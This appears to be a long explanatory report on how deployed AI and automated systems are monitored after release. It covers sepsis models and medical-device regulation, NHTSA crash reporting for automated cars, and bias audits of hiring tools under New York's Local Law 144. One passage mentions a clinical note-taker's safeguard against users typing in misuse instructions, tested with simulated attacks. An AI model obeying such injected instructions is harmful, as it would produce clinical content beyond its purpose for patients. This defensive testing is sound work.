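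By the time a model's alerts are checked against patient records, treatment has often altered the evidence. Suppose a good model correctly alerts doctors to 100 patients who are about to develop sepsis, and early antibiotics prevent it in 40 of them. The records will show 60 correct alerts and 40 false ones, so the model will appear less accurate the more cases it helps prevent. If the manufacturer then retrains it on these records, the model will learn that patients like those 40 are safe.

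Treatment can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood test, the order goes into the record and may raise the model's score. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found that the Epic model performed well when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. Its performance fell close to chance when they counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, when a warning would have been most useful.

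A hospital can avoid both problems by running a model for a few months before launch without showing anyone its scores. After launch, the hospital has no patients unaffected by the model to compare with unless it withholds some alerts at random, which is hard to justify if the alerts work.

A model that works well at one hospital may not work well at another. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model Across 9 Networked Hospitals in the US* (Lyons et al., 2023) found that the Epic model was better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without at some hospitals than at others in the same network. It tended to do worse where sepsis was more common, which is where a hospital would want it most. Each hospital therefore needs to check the model on its own patients, but many don't. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence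 and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reported that, in a 2023 survey, 65% of hospitals said they used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias.

It is also unclear who should do this checking. Manufacturers may not see patients' outcomes, and the hospitals that do often lack statisticians. US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions to the FDA, but if software fails to flag a patient's sepsis and the patient dies, the death will probably not be recognised as involving a software failure.

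### Recalls and missing follow-up data

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had been recalled a total of 182 times, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. A recall can mean anything from a software patch to withdrawal, and the fault need not lie in the AI. Still, better testing before release could plausibly have caught the faults that surfaced within a year.

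It is harder to judge whether devices with no recalls are safe. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the FDA's published documents on 692 devices and found that only 9% mentioned a prospective study after release. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) linked 943 adverse event reports to 823 devices over 14 years, and almost all the reports concerned a handful of devices. The other devices may be safe, or their failures may have gone unnoticed.

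### The FDA asks for methods

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and how to detect drift. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) states that many AI devices are evaluated mainly with retrospective tests or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The FDA had authorised 1,250 AI devices by about then, according to Medical Device Network (2025).

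The FDA was particularly interested in methods that hospitals or manufacturers already use at scale. It asked which measures they use, where they get their data, what triggers a closer look, how they divide the work between human reviewers and automated checks, and how they protect patients' privacy. Manufacturers had asked the FDA some of these same questions before the 2021 action plan.

According to the law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the FDA thinks a good monitoring plan contains procedures for spotting a change in performance, a process for finding the cause, and a plan for releasing a fix quickly, perhaps under a change control plan. This doesn't cover how to detect a change when the outcomes are late or distorted, which is the difficult part. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. A year later, the FDA does not appear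 to have published guidance based on the replies.

### What the MHRA's AI Airlock found

The MHRA tried to work through the problem with real products in its AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox where companies and the regulator test how existing rules apply to new technology. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products, chosen from 51 applications. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), four of the seven went through workshop discussions only. The developers tested the other three and analysed the results themselves, with advice from the MHRA, so the figures should be read with some caution.

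The most detailed results come from TORTUS, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes with a language model. Its maker has declared it a Class I device, so no outside body checks how the maker monitors it. The software is supposed to record what was said. If it invents a diagnosis, it is in effect giving clinical advice, which would put it in a higher class. In the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the company says 2.9% of the text chunks in real notes went beyond the intended purpose in this way. A filter that removes invented content cut this to 1.3%.

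Those percentages are per chunk, but a clinician reading the notes would care about the share of notes affected, which is higher because each note contains many chunks. In the MHRA's report, about 39% of notes had some possible out-of-scope content without safeguards, and about 20% did with them. The two sets of figures are consistent if a typical note has about 17 chunks, since the chance of at least one bad chunk in 17 is 39% at the higher per-chunk rate and 20% at the lower.

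TORTUS also had a safeguard against users who type in instructions to misuse the system. It worked well in simulated tests with many such attacks but had no significant effect in real use, because clinicians weren't attacking the system. A manufacturer that relied on the simulation would have overestimated how much the safeguard helped in practice.

The last safeguard is usually the clinician who checks the output, but the Airlock gave reasons to doubt that this check stays effective. The final notes scored 0.989 for precision, roughly the share of their content that the consultation supported. People who see that few errors tend to stop looking for them. The MHRA therefore suggests monitoring the checking itself, for instance by tracking how long clinicians spend on a note and how much they edit. Clinicians in the project pointed out that their own transcription might not be 99% accurate,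 which is a fair objection to holding software to a standard nobody has measured in people.

NHS England's tool for summarising hospital stays had the most developed change control plan. It covers changes to the prompt, the reference data, the underlying language model and the monitoring settings. NHS England would use the same measures to approve changes as it would to monitor the tool in daily use, such as the rate of invented content and whether summaries are complete. A new version that misses a threshold cannot go ahead. The team found that a second language model could help grade the summaries but could not be the only check, so clinicians still have to calibrate the scores.

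Choosing a threshold is hard for several of the other products. Eye2Gene helps identify inherited eye diseases. These are so rare, and their genetic tests so often inconclusive, that its developer may not have enough confirmed cases to tell whether the product is getting worse. DeepX AI, which sorts skin lesions, could perform well on average but badly on dark skin, and UK data on darker skin tones are scarce. Octopath looks for cancer on tissue slides, and its sensitivity was about 91% but varied noticeably from week to week as the patients changed. Its developer also reported that it found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists, and molecular staining suggested that many of the extra ones were real. If so, comparing it with pathologists would count some of its correct findings as errors.

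The developers wanted clearer rules. Panakeia, which makes a tool for bowel cancer slides, had improved its software without changing its purpose or risk, and could not tell from current guidance whether the update counted as significant. The MHRA acknowledged that manufacturers who are unsure may resubmit everything, which delays improvements, or may release changes without the scrutiny they needed. In 2026 the government published draft regulations that would put change control plans into UK law, but only for products that an approved body oversees. This would exclude TORTUS and other Class I devices.

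### The National Commission's proposals

In September 2025 the MHRA also set up an independent commission to advise it on new rules for AI in healthcare. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, which the MHRA (2026) summarised by group. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a health technology news report, reports that 73% of all respondents disagreed that current rules are sufficient for safety and performance standards, and 65% wanted more done on monitoring after release. These people chose to respond, so the percentages don't measure public or professional opinion.

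Views of the current framework differed by group. Among patients and the public, 77% thought it too loose or somewhat loose. Among industry respondents, 65% thought it too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. Clinicians were split, with 52% choosing one of the "loose" answers and 37% one of the "restrictive" answers. But a majority of every group, including industry, thought the rules on monitoring after release were insufficient.

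Manufacturers mostly objected to the cost and slowness of regulation. They asked for rules in proportion to risk, and one warned that excessive burdens could hold back technologies that would benefit patients. Clinicians worried more about who would be blamed. Several respondents said responsibility should not fall by default on the doctor or nurse using the software, who may have had no say in buying it. Clinicians also said workload already leads to under-reporting of safety incidents. Some did not know that the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, through which anyone can report a suspected problem with a medicine, also accepts reports on AI devices. The commissioners had agreed, according to the *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*, that unclear liability was significantly holding back adoption.

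The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its final report on 10 September. Its main proposal is staged authorisation, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to L-plates for learner drivers. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, at hospitals able to manage it, and would receive fuller authorisation if its results there were good enough. Monitoring would continue while the device is in use. The Commission also wants more regular performance reports from manufacturers, fines for those that break the law, and a way for the public to look up a device's safety record. On liability, it recommends contracts that state which risk controls the manufacturer and the hospital must each provide.

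Staged authorisation would produce evidence from real patients earlier and put fewer patients at risk if the model is bad. But it relies on hospitals being able to tell whether a model is working, which is what they find hardest. Jennifer Dixon, whose charity the Health Foundation carried out research for the Commission, said in the MHRA's announcement that the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed. The government promised a formal response to the report but does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

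## Crash reports from automated cars

Incident reports should work better for driving than for medicine, because a car crash leaves damage and usually witnesses, while a hospital may never learn that its software missed a case of sepsis. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) relies on the agency's legal power to demand information from manufacturers, so companies that ignore it risk fines.

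### Who must report, and how fast

The order covers two kinds of system. "Level 2" driver assistance, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed, but a human driver must keep watching the road. An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in a driverless taxi, is meant to do all the driving, at least under certain conditions.

NHTSA served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, ride-hailing firms and software developers, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). A company must report a crash if its system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver just before impact.

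Companies originally had to report a serious crash within one day of learning of it and update the report on the tenth day, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021). A crash was serious if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, a vehicle needed towing, or the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Companies with an ADS also had to report lesser incidents, even a scratch.

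NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, made no substantive changes. The second, which took effect in May 2023, gave companies five days to report some less serious crashes and revised the definition of an "engaged" system, according to *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023).

The third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, loosened the rules further. Companies now have five days to report the most severe crashes and can report the others monthly, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Minor ADS crashes must be reported only if the damage exceeds a threshold. A fall in the number of reports after June 2025 may therefore reflect the new rules rather than safer cars.

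Makers of Level 2 systems no longer have to report a crash just because the car needed towing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised this change, arguing that NHTSA should strengthen the programme. The criticism seems fair, because reports on Level 2 cars were already incomplete. Most of these cars belong to private owners, and NHTSA concedes that a manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch.

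NHTSA does not appear to have amended the order in 2026, but it is considering driving tests in addition to crash reports. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. OMB, the White House budget office, keeps a list of planned rules that includes an NHTSA proposal for repeatable driving tests and measures to track safety in use. NHTSA would first ask the public how to do this.

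### Sixteen crashes and a recall

The order is most useful for alerting NHTSA to possible problems. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into the robotaxi company Avride after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, an entry in an online register of such cases, describes cars that changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones, or hit objects partly blocking the lane. All 16 cars had a safety monitor in the driver's seat. On 20 August NHTSA received notice that Avride was recalling 223 vehicles for a software update.

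Only one of the crashes caused an injury, and it was minor. Even without a crash rate, NHTSA could see that the crashes together suggested a fault in how the software changes lanes, although any one of them alone might have looked like bad luck.

Avride replied that its number of incidents per mile had fallen steadily. Outsiders cannot check this from the reports, because the order does not require companies to say how far their cars have driven.

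### What Cruise left out

A crash in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023 was a harder test of the order. A human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, so the taxi drove about 20 feet further with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

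Cruise staff met NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and city officials the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff tried to play the full video at the meetings, but their internet connection was poor, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of the one-day report it filed with NHTSA.

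The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise said it had already shown the DMV the whole video at the first meeting. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. In November it recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responds after a collision.

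In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. NHTSA also made Cruise report its fleet's size and mileage, which the order itself does not require. The fines were small compared with the billions General Motors had spent on the business. Losing the permits did the business far more harm, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

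Under the order, Cruise sent NHTSA a report within a day, but the report omitted the fact that pointed to a software defect. Officials found out because the injury was severe enough for several agencies to ask questions and compare what they knew. A less conspicuous crash might not have received that attention. Some states later required incident reports on general AI models, and those reports also depend on the developer's own account.

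Less dramatic omissions are common. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model classify crashes from the companies' written accounts, then compared the results with the coded fields in the same reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of these from the written accounts. In at least 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag inflated, the account did not mention the airbag.

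The public sees even less than NHTSA does, because companies can ask the agency to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account. Those fields are among the most useful for working out what went wrong. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) raised this problem in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, over three deaths in which one of Tesla's systems was reportedly in use.

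### Why the reports don't give a crash rate

A company that reports more crashes than another may still be safer if its cars drove more miles. For example, 40 crashes over 20 million miles is a rate of 2 per million miles, while 10 crashes over 1 million miles is a rate of 10 per million. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but its competitors publish little or nothing.

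Companies also differ in how many of their crashes they detect. A car that sends data to its maker after every impact will generate more reports than one that doesn't, so NHTSA warns against treating the reports as statistically representative.

Even counting the crashes takes work. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), started with 1,692 crash records involving robotaxis and similar vehicles from 2021 to 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded about a quarter of these, which had happened off public roads or with a human driving, or were not really crashes. Of the remaining 736, they judged that only 159, or 22%, were serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police.

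That last step matters because the human figures come mostly from police reports. People don't report over half of US crashes to the police, including about a third of those with injuries. Comparing every robotaxi crash, however minor, with only the human crashes known to the police would make robotaxis look much worse than they are.

Severity is also hard to compare. The order's injury categories don't match the scale that police use, and phrases such as "minor damage" are vague. Towing is a poor measure of severity because robotaxi companies send a tow truck whenever a car can't resume driving itself, even if it is barely damaged. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was.

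### How many miles without a death are enough?

Deaths are also rare, a problem that better reports would not solve. If a company argues that its cars are safe because they have never killed anyone, simple arithmetic shows how far the cars must have driven to support that claim.

Suppose that each trial of a system has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

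(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure rate after 100 trials without a failure is about 3%. If the true rate were any higher, 100 trials would pass without a failure less than one time in 20. The true rate may be far lower, but the trials can't show that.

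In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. If each mile is a trial, then 3/n = 1.09/100,000,000, and n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The test would show only that the cars are probably no deadlier than human drivers. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

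One death during the driving raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, because the upper bound on the death rate becomes about 4.7 divided by the number of miles driven.

A fleet can miss a rare fault, as Cruise's did. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver. The chance of driving that far without such a collision was about 61% if one happened every 10 million miles, and 95% if one happened every 100 million. To find the fault earlier, Cruise would probably have had to simulate a person trapped under the car.

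Waymo had driven about 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, almost exactly RAND's figure, but those miles were not free of deaths. In January 2025, for example, a speeding driver in San Francisco crashed into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. That crash counts as a failure if the test includes every crash the car was involved in, but not if it includes only crashes the car caused.

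The calculation also assumes that every mile carries the same risk. Waymo keeps changing its software and moving into new areas, so its early miles are weaker evidence about its current cars. The national death rate is a crude benchmark too. On ordinary streets, drivers in Memphis have fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, according to Waymo research described by Awan (2026) in *Waymo research*.

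### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Injuries are already common enough to compare automated cars with human drivers. The newest peer-reviewed comparison is *Do Time of Day and Day of Week Matter*, by Waymo's own researchers, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. It has been accepted by *Traffic Injury Prevention*, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). The study combined crash records with detailed traffic counts to estimate how often people crash in a given place at a given hour. It then compared Waymo's record over 127 million driverless miles with the estimate for human drivers in the same places and at the same times.

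Awan reports that Waymo had 359 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, and that 189 of those avoided crashes would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Comparing Waymo with the all-day human average would understate its advantage, because people crash far more often after midnight and Waymo does about four times as large a share of its driving overnight as the average person.

But 359 crashes over 127 million miles is 2.8 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the human rate for all police-reported injury crashes at 1.5 per million in the same four urban areas. Waymo's human benchmark must therefore be about twice their rate, or more. Part of the difference probably comes from matching by time and place, and part from adding an estimate of unreported crashes, as Waymo's researchers did in earlier work, including Kusano and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash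 rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Both adjustments are reasonable, but they make the number of crashes avoided depend heavily on estimates about human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues, who don't work for Waymo, took the opposite approach. They left the police figures alone and counted only the Waymo crashes that a reasonable person might have reported. Over about 50 million driverless miles, they found:

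| Crashes | Waymo count | Waymo, per million miles | Human, per million miles | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60% to 75% lower) |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower (68% to 89% lower) |
| Running into the back of another vehicle | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower (63% to 98% lower) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 19% higher (62% lower to 269% higher) |

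The overall result is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers did. The finding for cyclists is too uncertain to support a conclusion. Waymo's crash rate ranged from 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco, and Austin had too few miles to judge.

Waymo's injury figure looks better partly because its car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang studied driverless cars from all companies and found that their crashes were less likely to injure someone than human drivers' crashes, but that excluding empty cars shrank this gap by about 42%.

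Neither comparison shows whether Waymo's competitors are safe, and both rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. Crash counts also leave out other problems. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) cites robotaxis that block emergency vehicles or illegally pass school buses. Three researchers had to read hundreds of crash accounts to produce the IIHS figures, which end in 2024. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president said the present system "isn’t good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". IIHS researchers want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and place, and to code crashes as it does in its other databases.

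### The UK's careful and competent driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average human driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Under the Act, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving, and a named company then becomes responsible for how it drives.

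This standard makes more sense than the average but is harder to measure. Researchers could remove drunk drivers' crashes from the human record, for example, but would also have to remove the miles those people drove drunk, which nobody records.

The Act also requires ministers to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish a report each year. Companies commit a crime if they withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. This offence was written specifically for companies that withhold or falsify safety information, whereas US prosecutors charged Cruise under a general law on false records.

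The Act creates inspectors who, like air accident investigators, investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. People may speak more openly to an investigator who isn't trying to prosecute them. A similar body in the US, the National Transportation Safety Board, is investigating a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near a school.

Much of the UK system has not started yet. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the full Act into operation in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. It asked for evidence on the safety principles that summer, and on much of the remaining detail that December. On that timetable, the UK will have no fully authorised self-driving vehicles to monitor until at least mid-2027.

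## Bias audits of hiring software

A rejected job applicant rarely learns whether software played a part, and even one who does can't tell from a single rejection whether the software treats a whole group worse. Detecting that requires comparing the results of many applicants. New York City's Local Law 144 required employers to obtain such a comparison and publish it. The city council passed the law in November 2021, it became law that December without the mayor's signature, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

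### Which tools and auditors count

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, that will "substantially assist or replace" human judgement.

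The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its final rules of April 2023. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. For example, the law applies if a company gives a software-generated CV score 40% of the weight and a written test and an interview 30% each, but not if it uses the same software and weights all three equally.

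An auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not keep a list of approved auditors.

The employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website, with the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group, and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. These duties fall on the employer, even though most employers rent the software from a vendor.

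### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If 200 men apply and 120 advance to the next stage, their selection rate is 60%. If 200 women apply and 80 advance, their rate is 40%, and their impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two.

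US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. New York City's Local Law 144 sets no threshold. According to the city's guidance, the law requires no particular action after a bad result, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected applicant could cite the published ratio in a lawsuit.

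The ratio is unstable for small groups. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, or 41.2%, while the group with the highest selection rate has a rate of 52.2%. The ratio is 0.79, just below four-fifths. If the tool had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.90.

The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This removes some unreliable figures, but it is a poor test of reliability because it depends on a group's share of applicants instead of its size. An auditor must report the ratio for a group of 10 among 200 applicants but can leave it out for a group of 1,500 among 100,000. The exemption also means the smallest minorities often get no figure.

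Some tools score applicants without selecting any. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio of the women's share to the men's is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.25.

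Auditors may also pool data from several employers and several kinds of job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for blurring the differences between positions in this way. With invented figures, the problem looks like this:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower group's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 (women) |
| Job B | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 (men) |
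| Both jobs pooled | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

Even a correct and stable ratio doesn't show whether the tool picks good workers. Tossing a coin would select about half of every group and produce ratios close to 1. A low ratio doesn't prove that a tool is unfair either, because the groups' qualifications for that job may differ. To find out, the employer would have to compare the scores with how well people later did the work, but it never sees how the people it rejected would have performed.

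### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

Some audits barely tested the tool. The rules allow invented "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores favour no group, so the audit could hardly have found bias in the tool.

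Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. The rules require dividing each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should be above 1. But 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors differed over which groups could serve as the comparison.

Missing data is a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Suppose a tool selects 55 of 100 women and 60% of men, so the women's ratio is 0.92. If another 30 applicants of unknown sex were all women, the ratio would be 0.71 if the tool rejected them all and 1.09 if it selected them all. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. This is an extreme case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one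 group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) also reported problems with the law's data requirements and metrics in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They work for Eticas, which sells software for these audits, so they had no obvious interest in criticizing the audits.

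### Exempt or breaking the law?

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, for the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). They found that 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

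The 95% of employers with no audit on their websites were not necessarily all breaking the law. Some may not use such software, or may have decided that they are exempt because a human's opinion counts for as much as the score. Others may have ignored the law, or commissioned an audit and disliked the result. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, and they have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

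The researchers wrote to the employers to check for mistakes, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed, and one company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. The 23 may all have been right, but each had decided for itself whether the law applied.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits, because a discrimination lawsuit based on a bad ratio could cost more than the maximum fine, which at $1,500 a day is $547,500 a year. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues also found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before their study began, and the employer did not answer their questions.

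The published results may therefore be better than the unpublished ones. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found, only nine were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one low ratio in 53% of audits. These results are closer than they look, because a full table has 23 ratios. If each had a 9 in 386 chance of being low, independently of the others, about 42% of tables would contain at least one low ratio.

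The students' search was largely limited to employers that recruit Cornell students, mostly for professional jobs, and it could not find notices that employers send only after someone applies. It also took place only a few months after enforcement began.

Some employers reacted by avoiding the software, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). This removes any bias the tool would have introduced, but human recruiters then assess the applicants, and nobody has to publish impact ratios for those recruiters.

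### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling the city's 311 helpline. 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. One caller was advised to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

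DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving doubts about the auditors' independence and their data. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies came from lists of employers known to have posted audits, so the comparison gives little information about employers that posted none.

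DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, check that audits are renewed each year, and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to look fully into the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Because DCWP received few complaints and did not search for violations itself, it would expect to see little evidence of non-compliance whether or not employers were complying.

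Sources differ on how much more DCWP could do. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively or demand documents. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI sells these audits, report that the law allows proactive enforcement but that DCWP rarely uses it. DCWP may be able to open a case without a complaint but unable to force an employer to hand over evidence at that stage.

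Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that scores or ranks job applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool. New York has made neither change, although City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Since January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

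### The UK Information Commissioner's audits

The UK has no equivalent of Local Law 144. Between August 2023 and May 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, carried out voluntary audits of companies that make or supply AI recruitment tools. The tools searched for candidates, scored CVs, or assessed people through games, written answers and video interviews. The audits did not cover generative AI or emotion detection.

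The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) says that auditors read policies, design documents and system specifications, and interviewed compliance and technical staff. They covered the same ten areas at each company, including accuracy and bias, security, human review, and what candidates were told. Auditors in New York City may see only a table of results, and the city's law does not guarantee them access to anything more.

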